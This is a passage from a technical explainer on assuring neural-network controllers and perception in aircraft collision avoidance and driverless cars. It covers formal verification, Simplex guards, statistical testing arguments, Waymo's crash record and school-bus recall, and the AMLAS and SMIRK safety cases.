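The first attempt usually found a collision in under a minute, and the aircraft also collided when the original networks controlled them from the same starting point. Bak and Tran describe four encounters in detail, two from that attempt and two from later searches over narrower ranges of speed.

| Drone's speed (ft/s) | Intruder's speed (ft/s) | What happened |
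|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | The drone turned as soon as the intruder came into range, but was too slow to get away |
| 114 | 1,100 | The drone had left the intruder's path, and the system turned it back |
| 964 | 1,198 | The system kept advising right turns in the last few seconds, when stopping would probably have avoided the collision |
| 111 | 390 | The advisory flipped from weak left to strong right shortly before the collision |

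The 114-foot-per-second case is the most worrying. The intruder was coming up from behind, and for seven seconds the system correctly advised no turn. It then advised right turns for the remaining 54 seconds, until the two aircraft were 254 feet apart. The starting positions and speeds in the paper imply that the drone would have missed the intruder by more than 4,000 feet if it had flown straight on. Property 3 does not apply to this encounter because it covers only intruders almost dead ahead.

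The flip in the last row probably happened because the network receives the direction to the intruder as an angle between −180 and 180 degrees. When an intruder directly behind the drone drifts slightly to one side, this input can jump from one end of the range to the other. The advisory changed exactly when the input jumped.

Bak and Tran then looked for conditions under which the system was safe. With a finer grid and drone speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, they completed a proof by checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second the proof failed, and they found the 964-foot-per-second encounter. It barely counts as a near-collision, because the aircraft were 498.5 feet apart when they lost vertical separation.

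Even the successful proof covers only the rounded system, so the original networks could still fail at those speeds. A manufacturer could make the proof apply to the system that flies by building the rounding into the aircraft. Bak and Tran expect this to reduce performance slightly.

### What random simulation would have missed

The developers had earlier simulated 1.5 million encounters. For comparison, Bak and Tran ran 200 batches of the same size under their own idealised conditions, 100 with both aircraft at the same altitude and 100 with the vertical gap closing. At the same altitude, a batch contained 17.07 unsafe paths on average, or about one in 88,000 encounters. With the gap closing, the average was 0.07, or seven unsafe paths in 150 million encounters, so at least 93 of those 100 batches contained none.

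The simulations also missed the more extreme cases. At the same altitude, the fastest drone in any simulated collision was flying at 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision with the drone flying at 882. Most simulated collisions involved a slow drone and a fast intruder, with average speeds of 133 and 998 feet per second.

These figures are not accident rates, because Bak and Tran drew speeds and directions evenly from the whole operating range, and real traffic is not spread evenly. The earlier simulations used realistic manoeuvres and sensor noise, and put the chance of a near-collision at about one in 10,000 encounters. That figure is higher, but it doesn't separate collisions due to the noise from those due to the networks. The backward search shows that the networks alone can cause collisions.

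It also exposes a weakness in the way engineers usually judge these systems, which is by comparing the number of simulated near-collisions with and without them. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of this kind, that TCAS cuts the risk of a midair collision by a factor of about eight when one of the two aircraft carries it. A system can do well on this measure and still cause some collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

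Bak and Tran analysed an early prototype, as their title states, so none of this is evidence against the equipment that regulators have approved. According to the 2025 review by Katz and colleagues, the accepted versions of ACAS X choose advisories by dynamic programming, the method behind the original lookup table. These versions also account for uncertainty about where the intruder is, which the idealised model leaves out.

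### Closed-loop proofs by 2026

Most other closed-loop tools work forwards. They take a set of possible starting states, calculate a set that contains every state the system could reach by the next step, and repeat. These sets are usually a little too large, and the excess can build up from step to step. According to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), this buildup was often severe in early methods.

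*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four such tools on 12 benchmarks. All four proved that a neural cruise control keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car in front starts to brake. Three of them also proved that a simulated unicycle reaches its target. No tool could settle a spacecraft-docking benchmark. Simulated dockings looked stable, but the calculated set of reachable states grew too large to be useful.

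One benchmark uses a collision-avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend. The aircraft starts about 130 feet above an intruder and is descending towards it. The gap must stay above 100 feet for ten seconds. Pilots can respond to each advisory with more or less acceleration, so two of the tools tested both an intermediate response and the least helpful one.

| Initial descent (ft/s) | Middling response | Least helpful response |
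|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 | Proved | Violation found |
| 25.5 | Violation found | Violation found |
| 28.5 | Violation found | Violation found |

The bottom row is not evidence against the networks. The model limits acceleration to a third of gravity, and at that rate an aircraft descending at 28.5 feet per second loses about another 37 feet before it levels off. It would end up at most 96 feet above the intruder, whatever the advisory. The requirement is also stricter than avoiding a collision, because the aircraft are still 15 seconds from losing horizontal separation when the ten seconds end.

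The tools solved essentially the same benchmarks as in 2025, although one of them, JuliaReach, cut the time for a double-pendulum proof from 40 minutes to 14. The networks have at most a thousand units, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. The cruise control, for example, receives the distance to the car in front as a number, so a proof about it does not cover a camera that misjudges that distance.

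The results also depend on how the model treats time. Three tools proved that a controller brings a pendulum into its target range by a deadline. The fourth, immrax, found that it does not, because immrax models the network as responding continuously, while the other three model it as updating its command at fixed intervals.

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, used a theorem prover to show that a model of a highway car never collides during a trip of any length, not just during five seconds, even if its reaction time and braking force vary. The model has a single lane with cars ahead or behind. When they applied it to a neural-network controller trained in a driving simulator, they found that the simulator did not match the written specification. After trying to fix this, they still found many counterexamples, which they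 attribute to problems in the training environment.

A failed proof can at least show where a controller needs to change. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) describes a repair method for controllers that engineers can write exactly as logic circuits. The method uses the failed analysis to determine what the repair must achieve, then patches a small part of the circuit.

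### The Simplex pattern

Engineers who cannot prove that a network is safe can put a guard around it. The standard design is the *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha pioneered for control systems. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes its three components. A high-performance controller, here a neural network, normally runs the system and need not be trusted. A safe controller can perform a simple action, such as stopping a vehicle. A monitor watches the system's state and switches to the safe controller when it detects danger.

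The safe controller is usually clumsy, so switching to it makes performance worse. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) adds a step to make switching less frequent. If the network proposes an action that fails the safety check, the guard sends back the constraint that the action violated and requests another proposal. It uses the safe controller's action only if the new proposal also fails.

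They prove that the system always takes a safe action, on three assumptions:

- The check is sound, so any action that passes it really is safe.
- The system starts in a state where a safe action is available, and taking that action always leads to another such state.
- The system stays within the conditions for which the first two assumptions hold.

The proof is short because every action the system takes either has passed the check or is the safe action itself. The proof assumes nothing about the network, which could be any size and trained on anything. This is the purest form of the system-level position, and the guarantee depends entirely on whether the three assumptions hold.

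### A table of the network's mistakes

Engineers have another option for ACAS Xu, because its networks are compressed copies of a lookup table and can be compared with it. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, do this for two simplified open-source systems, one that advises on turns and one that advises on climbs and descents. They train networks on every entry in the table, then test them on every entry and store the correct advisory wherever a network gets it wrong. In flight, the system rounds its inputs to the nearest table entry and uses the network only if there is no stored correction for that entry.

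| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table entries per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Entries the networks get right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Time per advisory, on a workstation processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

With this design, a worse network makes the system larger but no less correct. Overfitting is also not a concern, because the table contains every input the network will ever receive.

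Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the 4 GiB or more that a table-based ACAS X would need, and with the 512 MB of memory in a current flight computer. The comparison is too favourable to the safety net, because the simplified systems cover far fewer situations than ACAS X. The turning system has about 2.15 million table entries. A plain list of the right advisory for each, at one byte per entry, would take about 2 MiB, less than half the size of the safety net. For climbs and descents, the plain list would take about 35 MiB, compared with 223 MiB for the safety net, although Christensen and colleagues estimate that more compact storage would reduce the safety net to 20 MiB.

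The case for using networks at all therefore depends on the full-sized problem, which nobody has tried yet. Christensen and colleagues put its size at about 1.2 billion entries for each part of the turning system, over 20,000 times as many as now. They warn against treating their figures as a size estimate for a real product.

The safety net guarantees only that the system gives the same advice as the table at the table's entries. Between entries it rounds, whereas the original system interpolates. An earlier safety net avoided this by using verification tools to compare the network with the table over 304,000 continuous boxes of inputs. That comparison covered only aircraft at the same altitude and at one fixed pair of speeds.

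Agreement with the table also does not establish that the drone avoids collisions. If following the table's advice leads to a collision, the safety net will reproduce it. The simplified turning system also fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, which excludes the slow drones and fast intruders involved in most of Bak and Tran's simulated collisions.

The two studies do point to the same weak spot. Christensen and colleagues found that their turning networks made proportionally more mistakes than the others in typical training runs, and they think a likely reason is that angles jump between −180 and 180 degrees. They suggest replacing each angle with its sine and cosine, which don't jump, but they have not tried it.

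### Seeing the hazard, recovering from it, and failing separately

Most guards have no complete table to consult and must detect danger for themselves. Bansal and colleagues build on an earlier guard for driverless cars that uses lidar and a conventional algorithm to detect obstacles. The algorithm is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance x if its height y satisfies

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the settings. Suppose k is 0.01 and b is 0.2 metres (invented figures). The guard then detects a standing adult 1.7 metres tall at up to 150 metres. It is sure to detect a person lying in the road, 0.3 metres high, only within 10 metres. A car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared can stop in that distance from about 43 km/h, if it starts braking instantly. Above that speed, the guarantee doesn't cover people lying in the road. The formula is still useful, because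 it converts a vague hope that the guard will see people into a speed limit that an engineer can enforce.

A monitor has to detect a hazard while the safe controller can still deal with it. By the benchmark's standard, the aircraft descending at 28.5 feet per second could not be saved even when the encounter began. The monitor therefore needs to know the set of states from which the safe controller can recover, and switch to that controller before the system leaves the set. For a simple machine such as a pendulum, Nesti and colleagues calculate part of this set mathematically. For more complicated systems, engineers can train a neural network to estimate it, but then someone has to justify trusting that network.

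Delays shrink the set. TCAS allows five seconds for a pilot to respond, and two aircraft closing at 1,000 feet per second cover almost a mile in that time. Switching earlier leaves more room, but the clumsy backup controller takes over more often, and repeated switching between two controllers can itself make a system unstable.

The guard must also keep working when the network fails. Nesti and colleagues run both on one chip, with a small supervising program that gives each its own memory and processor time. The network runs under Linux with a large amount of third-party code, while the monitor, the safe controller and the connections to the sensors and motors run separately. A crash or cyberattack on the network's side should leave the guard intact, but a false sensor reading would still reach both sides. The collision-avoidance safety net has the same weakness, because a wrong measurement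 of the distance to the intruder makes the system look up the wrong entry, even if the table is correct.

Designers sometimes want to relax this separation. The lidar guard can only trigger a full stop, and without data on which obstacles are in the car's lane, it does so more often than necessary. The driving network detects lanes, but safety standards prohibit a guard from relying on unverified information of this kind. Bansal and colleagues set out conditions under which they think an exception is safe. They distinguish lane detection, which doesn't depend on the network's obstacle detection, from functions that do and could pass on its errors. But lane and obstacle detection can use the same sensor data, so low sun might disrupt both at once.

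## Driverless cars and the amount of testing a failure rate needs

Proofs and stored corrections worked for the ACAS Xu networks because those networks take only a few numbers as input. The makers of a driverless car cannot do the same for everything its cameras and lidar might detect on a street, but they can drive the car, count its failures and estimate how often it will fail. The number of miles needed depends mainly on how rare a failure they want to rule out.

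### Three divided by the failure rate

Suppose a function fails on any one trial with probability p, and the trials are independent of each other. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. An engineer who wants to claim a failure rate below p needs enough trials that a function with a rate of p would probably have failed at least once. If the engineer accepts a 5% chance of being fooled, then

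(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

because ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. Claiming a rate below 1 in 100 therefore takes about 300 trials without a failure, and claiming a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. If one failure occurs along the way, the requirement rises to about 4.7/p, and with two failures to about 6.3/p.

Engineers call this 95% confidence, meaning that a function with a failure rate of p or worse would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that a function that passes is 95% likely to be good enough, because that also depends on how good it was likely to be before the test.

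Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the rule requires testers to draw trials at random from the operational profile, in an environment that matches the real one, and to judge correctly whether each trial was a failure. The trials must also be independent. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 30,000 in under 17 minutes, but consecutive images are nearly identical, so that many images without a failure amount to far fewer than 30,000 independent trials.

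### Applying the rule to road deaths

In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation treated each mile as a trial and calculated that a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Google's test fleet had 55 cars at the time and had driven about 1.3 million miles in six years.

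Even a car much safer than human drivers can fail this test. Over 275 million miles, a car as dangerous as human drivers has a 5% chance of causing no deaths. The chance is 22% for a car half as dangerous and 74% for one a tenth as dangerous. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated the mileage needed when some failures occur.

| Aim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
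|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Show that the rate is no higher, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure a rate like this to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that a car is 20% better, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

The required mileage grows quickly as the car's true rate approaches the human rate. Detecting a 5% reduction in deaths would take 215 billion miles. The human rate itself fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because carmakers improved their designs. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate their cars' safety before release by test-driving alone.

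Two 1993 papers, one by Butler and Finelli and the other by Littlewood and Strigini, had already made the general argument that testing cannot establish ultra-low failure rates. To explain why, Bloomfield and Rushby note that if a system has run for n hours without failing and we know nothing else about it, it has about a 50% chance of running for another n hours without failing. One way to get this figure is to treat all failure rates as equally likely beforehand. The chance of surviving m more hours is then n/(n + m), which is one half when m equals n.

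The billion hours of testing behind an aviation-grade claim amount to about 115,000 years, and passing them gives only even odds of another billion hours without a failure. A thousand copies running in parallel would still take more than a century. Reaching 95% confidence, under the 3/p rule, would take three times as long. This is true whether or not the software is learned. Reviewers of conventional aircraft software avoid the problem because they have other evidence.

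### How prior confidence shortens a test

*Conservative Bayesian inference* combines such evidence with test results. A reviewer who has examined a function's design states how confident they are that it has no faults and so will never fail. If it does have faults, its failure rate is unknown, so the method assumes the value least favourable to the claim.

Suppose the claim is that a function fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands, and the reviewer is 90% confident that it never fails in its operating domain. The least favourable assumption for the other 10% is a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000. A function with that rate just violates the claim, and it is more likely to survive testing than any worse function. After n demands without a failure, the probability that the claim is true is at least

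0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − p)ⁿ), with p = 1/10,000

This reaches 95% when (1 − p)ⁿ falls to 0.474, which takes about 7,500 demands. Without the prior, the 3/p rule requires about 30,000. The reduction depends heavily on how confident the reviewer was before testing.

| Prior confidence that the function never fails | Failure-free demands needed |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0 |
| 90% | 7,500 |
| 80% | 15,600 |
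| 50% | 29,400 |
| 10% | 51,400 |

The first row shows how much this method depends on the reviewer's starting probability, because a reviewer who starts at 95% needs no tests. A reviewer who starts at 10% needs more tests than the 3/p rule gives. This can happen because the rule's 95% is based on how often a bad function would pass, while the 95% here is the probability that the claim is true.

A 90% prior cuts the required testing to about a quarter for any small target rate. For road deaths, it would reduce 275 million miles to about 69 million, which is still far more than a test fleet could drive before release.

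Prior confidence helps more with predictions. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if reviewers are 95% confident that a system has no faults, n hours without a failure make another 10n failure-free hours likely. The chance is about 96% even under the least favourable assumption about how often a faulty system would fail. If all failure rates were considered equally likely beforehand, the chance would be 1 in 11.

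Bloomfield and Rushby use this to spread the required evidence over a system's life, a method they call *bootstrapping*. In the first year few copies are in use, so the operator might need confidence in only 100,000 hours, which takes 10,000 hours of testing. Each year of successful operation then supports a claim about the next year, which has more hours of operation.

Early users face more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this acceptable because the estimated risk is low enough from the start. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, has criticised bootstrapping that relies only on tests and accumulated experience but, by Bloomfield and Rushby's account, accepts bootstrapping that starts from justified prior confidence.

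### Whether anyone could have that confidence in a perception network

If a function fails once inside its operating domain, the probability that it never fails drops to zero, however confident the reviewer was beforehand. Perception networks fail too often for such prior confidence to be believable.

The prior can also be about a low failure rate rather than perfection. Suppose the reviewer is 90% confident that the network fails on no more than 1 in 100,000 demands. The same calculation then requires about 8,300 failure-free demands, only slightly more than the 7,500 required before. The 90% is hard to justify, however. Reviewers of conventional software get that confidence from reading the design, but they cannot read a network's weights in that way.

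A group led from the University of Liverpool has proposed another source of confidence. In 2022, Dong, Huang and colleagues, in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, described a reliability model for classifiers that combines robustness tests with the operational profile. In outline, engineers do the following:

1. Divide the possible inputs into cells so small that every input in a cell has the same correct label.
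2. Estimate how often an input met in use will fall into each cell.
3. Estimate what share of the inputs in each cell the network misclassifies.
4. Multiply the two estimates for each cell and add up the results.

The total estimates G, Bensalem and colleagues' probability of failure on a random input. The Liverpool model gives more weight to scenes a car meets more often, whereas averaging robustness over a set of test images would give an everyday scene the same weight as one a car meets once a year. The model also measures how much of a cell the network gets wrong, while a verifier only determines whether the cell contains a counterexample. Dong and colleagues argue that total robustness is seldom achievable and that users can accept a small, known share of errors. They tried the model on simulated underwater vehicles and a real ground vehicle, and present it as a way to supply the prior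 that Bayesian methods need.

This prior is better founded than a reviewer's general impression, but much of the difficulty shifts to estimating the operational profile. Camera images have too many cells to test them all, so engineers have to sample. If the operating data contain no one lying in the road, the cells showing such a person get almost no weight, and the network could fail on all of them with little effect on the total. Supporting a prior of 1 in 100,000 would also require estimating the profile and the cell errors to that accuracy, and gathering the data could take as much effort as the tests the prior was supposed to save.

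### Waymo's record to June 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has collected most of its evidence after release by running a driverless taxi service. By the end of June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, about 200 times the mileage of Google's test fleet in 2015. Waymo compares its crashes in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area with those of human drivers in the same places.

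| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

The first row corresponds to about three crashes where the benchmark predicts 58. For pedestrians, there were seven injury crashes where it predicts 93.

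The total mileage is very close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but that isn't enough to draw a conclusion about deaths. They calculated that figure for a record with no deaths, using a national death rate that includes freeways and country roads. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result. But for injuries, the mileage is well above the 161 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated for detecting a 20% improvement, and the reported improvement is much larger than 20%.

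Waymo's researchers build the benchmark from police records and traffic counts for passenger vehicles, leaving out freeways. They give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, since dense areas have more crashes. They also count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so dividing crashes by the miles of all vehicles would make human drivers look nearly twice as safe as they are.

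Human drivers fail to report an estimated 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the injury benchmark to compensate. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles and the reduction would still be about 74%. The benchmark ranges from 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo's rate stays between 0.52 and 0.86. The reduction is therefore larger in San Francisco (90%) than in Phoenix (71%) mostly because the human drivers and streets differ between the two cities.

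### Independent checks and criticism

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, analysed about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles. Companies must report even trivial contacts to the federal government, so IIHS researchers first judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Only 22% of 736 reports involving automated vehicles qualified, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to the reduction found in its own analysis.

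The two analyses agree less on individual cities. In San Francisco the institute found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, and in Austin it found 4% more, though it warned that the Austin sample was small. Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin. These results don't contradict each other, because the analyses measure different outcomes over different periods, but the figures for single cities are less dependable than the overall figure.

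Automatic emergency braking can explain only a small part of the difference between Waymo's crash figures and those of human drivers. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports critics' argument that Waymo compares new cars with expensive sensors to a fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers, so its figures mainly demonstrate the value of such braking. By Waymo's account, automatic braking prevents about half of the crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead, and those make up about a quarter of all crashes, so it would prevent roughly an eighth of the total. Waymo's biggest advantage is at intersections, where it had 15 injury crashes and the benchmark predicts 404. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo of insurance claims over 25 million miles found that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than the whole human fleet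 and 90% fewer than cars from 2018 to 2021.

The point about distracted drivers is harder to answer. The benchmark includes people who were drunk or looking at their phones, and no one knows how many miles such people drive, so researchers cannot calculate a crash rate for everyone else. The comparison supports the claim that replacing average drivers with Waymo's cars would prevent injuries on these streets, but a sober, attentive driver cannot use it to judge whether the taxi is safer than they are.

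### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Georgia failed to do so. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo traced some such incidents to a software fault that made its cars slow or stop for a bus and then drive on. Waymo updated the software on 17 November and filed a formal recall covering 3,067 vehicles in December.

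The violations continued. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the Austin school district had counted 24 by January 2026. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a second inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, to determine whether the update had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had significantly improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March. Judging that record by the 3/p rule requires knowing how many stopped buses the cars had met since March, which Waymo's statement does not include.

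Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that none of the incidents under investigation in January involved a collision, so crash statistics could not have revealed this fault. Some invented figures show how little such a fault can affect crash totals. Suppose a car meets a loading school bus once every 50,000 miles, wrongly passes one bus in 100, and injures a child on one wrongful pass in 1,000. In 271 million miles it would commit about 54 violations, with a 5% chance that any of them injured a child.

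Waymo says its cars do better than human drivers around school buses, and that may be true. In one Austin incident, on 12 January 2026, five other cars also passed the bus illegally. But a software fault can affect every car running that software until someone finds and removes the fault. In the Infobae report, Koopman made the related criticism that safety dashboards can serve as public relations and play down unusual cases.

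### What the miles measure

In the January incident, the software did much of what it should have. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigators, the car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

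This is hard to count as a success or a failure of the learned function. The software did not resolve on its own whether the bus was loading, but it stopped the car and referred the question to a person, who gave the wrong answer. Waymo's mileage measures the learned perception, the conventional software, the sensors, the brakes and the remote staff together, and it also depends on the choice of roads. Analysts caution that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

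Some of those miles were also driven without passengers, so fewer people could be injured. Waymo points out that its airbag figures, which don't depend on whether anyone is in the car, show a similar reduction.

Waymo's crash record is good evidence about its taxi service but weak evidence about the perception network. Many detection errors could occur without appearing in the record. A carmaker that used the same network with fewer sensors and no remote staff could not claim Waymo's crash rate.

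### Updates and new cities

The 3/p rule assumes that every trial tests the same thing. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes a message from Lorenzo Strigini, a co-author of the 1993 paper, noting that the RAND calculation assumes that the system and the way people use it stay the same. Waymo's 271 million miles combine many versions of its software and hardware. In principle, the count restarts with each change unless engineers can show that the change preserves or improves the relevant behaviour.

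Waymo defends combining miles from different versions by arguing that dividing them would leave too few for each version, and that researchers did the same for emergency braking. Combining them is reasonable for measuring what the technology has achieved so far, but it gives weaker evidence about the version now on the road. Waymo's cars added about 50 million miles between its last two reports. If one version had driven all of them, its injury rate would be clear enough, with about 34 crashes where the benchmark rate would give 189. But 50 million miles without a death would only rule out a death rate above 6 per 100 million miles, which is more than five times the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used.

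Developers also use updates to remove faults. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model in which finding and repairing faults substantially improves long-run safety, even when the repairs are imperfect. But a year after the school-bus update, regulators are still asking whether it worked. Waymo therefore bases its release decisions on tests of each new version and on a *safety case*, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for its intended use, and treats the crash record as a later check.

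A new city changes the operational profile. Waymo's comparison covers five cities, none of which gets much snow, but the company already operates in more than ten, according to Infobae. After the incidents in Austin, Waymo met with the school district to review how it collected data on the buses' light patterns, a local detail that driving in other cities may not have covered.

The first miles in a new city can establish little about a driverless car's crash rate, as Waymo's record in Atlanta shows. Waymo reports 100% fewer crashes with serious injury or death there than the human benchmark, because it had none in 8.6 million miles. By the 3/p rule, that record only rules out rates above about 0.35 per million miles, which is higher than the human benchmark of 0.22. Human drivers who crash at the benchmark rate would have about a 15% chance of covering the same distance without such a crash.

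## A pedestrian detector's safety case and the Tempe crash

Waymo could only build its crash record by putting cars on public roads. Before release, a developer has to rely on other evidence, such as test results, hazard analyses and records of how the training data was collected. A safety case, like the one behind Waymo's release decisions, is the argument that this evidence is enough. A Swedish group has published a complete one for a learned pedestrian detector, so anyone can compare the argument with the numbers. A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 shows that such an argument has to cover much more than the detector.

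### Claims, argument and evidence

A safety case begins with a claim about a system in a particular setting, for example that a braking system is acceptably safe on dry country roads in daylight. The *argument* divides this claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly. Engineers also state their assumptions, because the claim no longer holds if one is false. As Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) note in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, standards and regulations already require safety cases in nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control.

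For a pedestrian detector, the smaller claims might be that the engineers chose the right requirements, that the training images represent the roads where the car will drive, that the detector passed its tests, and that it works as well in the car as in the laboratory. Test results support only the third claim, and the others rest largely on judgement. Inferring the main claim from these four also takes judgement, because the engineers may have overlooked another claim it depends on.

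### From a hazard to a number

Paterson and colleagues at the University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for producing the part of a safety case that covers a learned component. Its six stages run alongside development, and the team may return to an earlier stage if it finds a problem in a later one. Their running example is a network that detects stop signs.

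| Stage | What the team must produce | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the component, and the component's safety requirements | Find a stop sign in 95% of images taken within 80 metres of it |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable targets for performance and robustness, with reasons to think they are the right ones | A minimum detection score that holds in rain, fog and glare |
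| 3. Data | Data requirements, and separate data sets for development, internal tests and verification | Remove signs not found in Britain from German photographs, and add synthetic images of heavy rain |
| 4. Learning | The model, a log of design decisions and internal test results | Choose the candidate with the best balance of missed and false detections |
| 5. Verification | Results on unseen data from people who did not develop the model, with proofs where feasible | Find the amount of fog at which the score falls below the minimum |
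| 6. Deployment | A log of assumptions, tests in the target system and plans for monitoring | Repeat the tests after compressing the network for the car's computer |

Each stage also produces a section of the written argument.

The first two stages link hazards to numbers. A car that misses a stop sign may drive into a junction and hit someone, so the engineers decide how many missed signs would be acceptable, perhaps by comparing the car with a careful human driver. Suppose they allow one missed sign in 10,000 miles, and the car passes 1,000 signs over that distance (invented figures). The chance of missing any one sign must then be no more than 1 in 1,000.

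The camera takes many images of each sign as the car approaches, and the driving software needs to find the sign in only some of them. Paterson and colleagues use the frame rate, the car's top speed and its worst braking performance to set the requirement of detecting the sign in 95% of images taken within 80 metres. They also limit false detections to under 1% per image and position errors to 1.2 metres.

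Whether 95% is enough depends on how the misses are distributed. If the detector misses 5% of the images of every sign, the software will still recognise every sign. If it misses one sign in twenty completely, perhaps because branches hide part of the sign, it can still meet the 95% requirement while missing 50 times as many signs as the invented target allows.

In the second stage, engineers translate these requirements into terms that machine-learning developers use. Paterson and colleagues ask for a *mean average precision* of at least 0.90. This score combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are real, and how closely its boxes fit the signs. A good result on one can offset a poor one on another, so the safety case also has to show that a detector with this score meets the three original requirements.

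AMLAS covers only the component, so Paterson and colleagues tell engineers to combine it with a method that covers the rest of the system. Experience with a tool for diagnosing prostate cancer supports this advice. After deployment, users encountered hazards missing from the original analysis, such as the tool correctly detecting cancer but marking too little of the affected tissue.

### An emergency brake in a simulator

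In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues applied AMLAS to SMIRK, an emergency braking system they built for a driving simulator. They published the code, the images and the safety case, which contains the 34 items AMLAS prescribes.

The detector's developers kept its operating domain as small as they could. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road, in clear weather with the sun overhead and no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, either standing still or moving in a straight line at less than 15 km/h. Pedestrians who are sitting or lying down are outside the domain.

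SMIRK acts when its radar finds an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds. At top speed, that object is about 78 metres away. YOLOv5, a widely used detection network with about 7.5 million parameters in this version, then looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image. If it finds one, another network checks whether the object is *out of distribution*, meaning unlike the training data. The object must also satisfy some simple rules, such as that pedestrians do not fly. If it passes every check, the car brakes at full power.

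The out-of-distribution check uses an *autoencoder*, a network that learns to compress an image and then rebuild it. It tends to rebuild objects badly if they differ from those in its training images. SMIRK rejects an object if the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels is above 0.004.

Borg and colleagues first applied this check to whole images. It detected large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but not a strange object on the road, because the background made up most of the image. They then applied it only to the area around each detected object. The check was still unreliable at close range, so they switched it off for objects within 10 metres.

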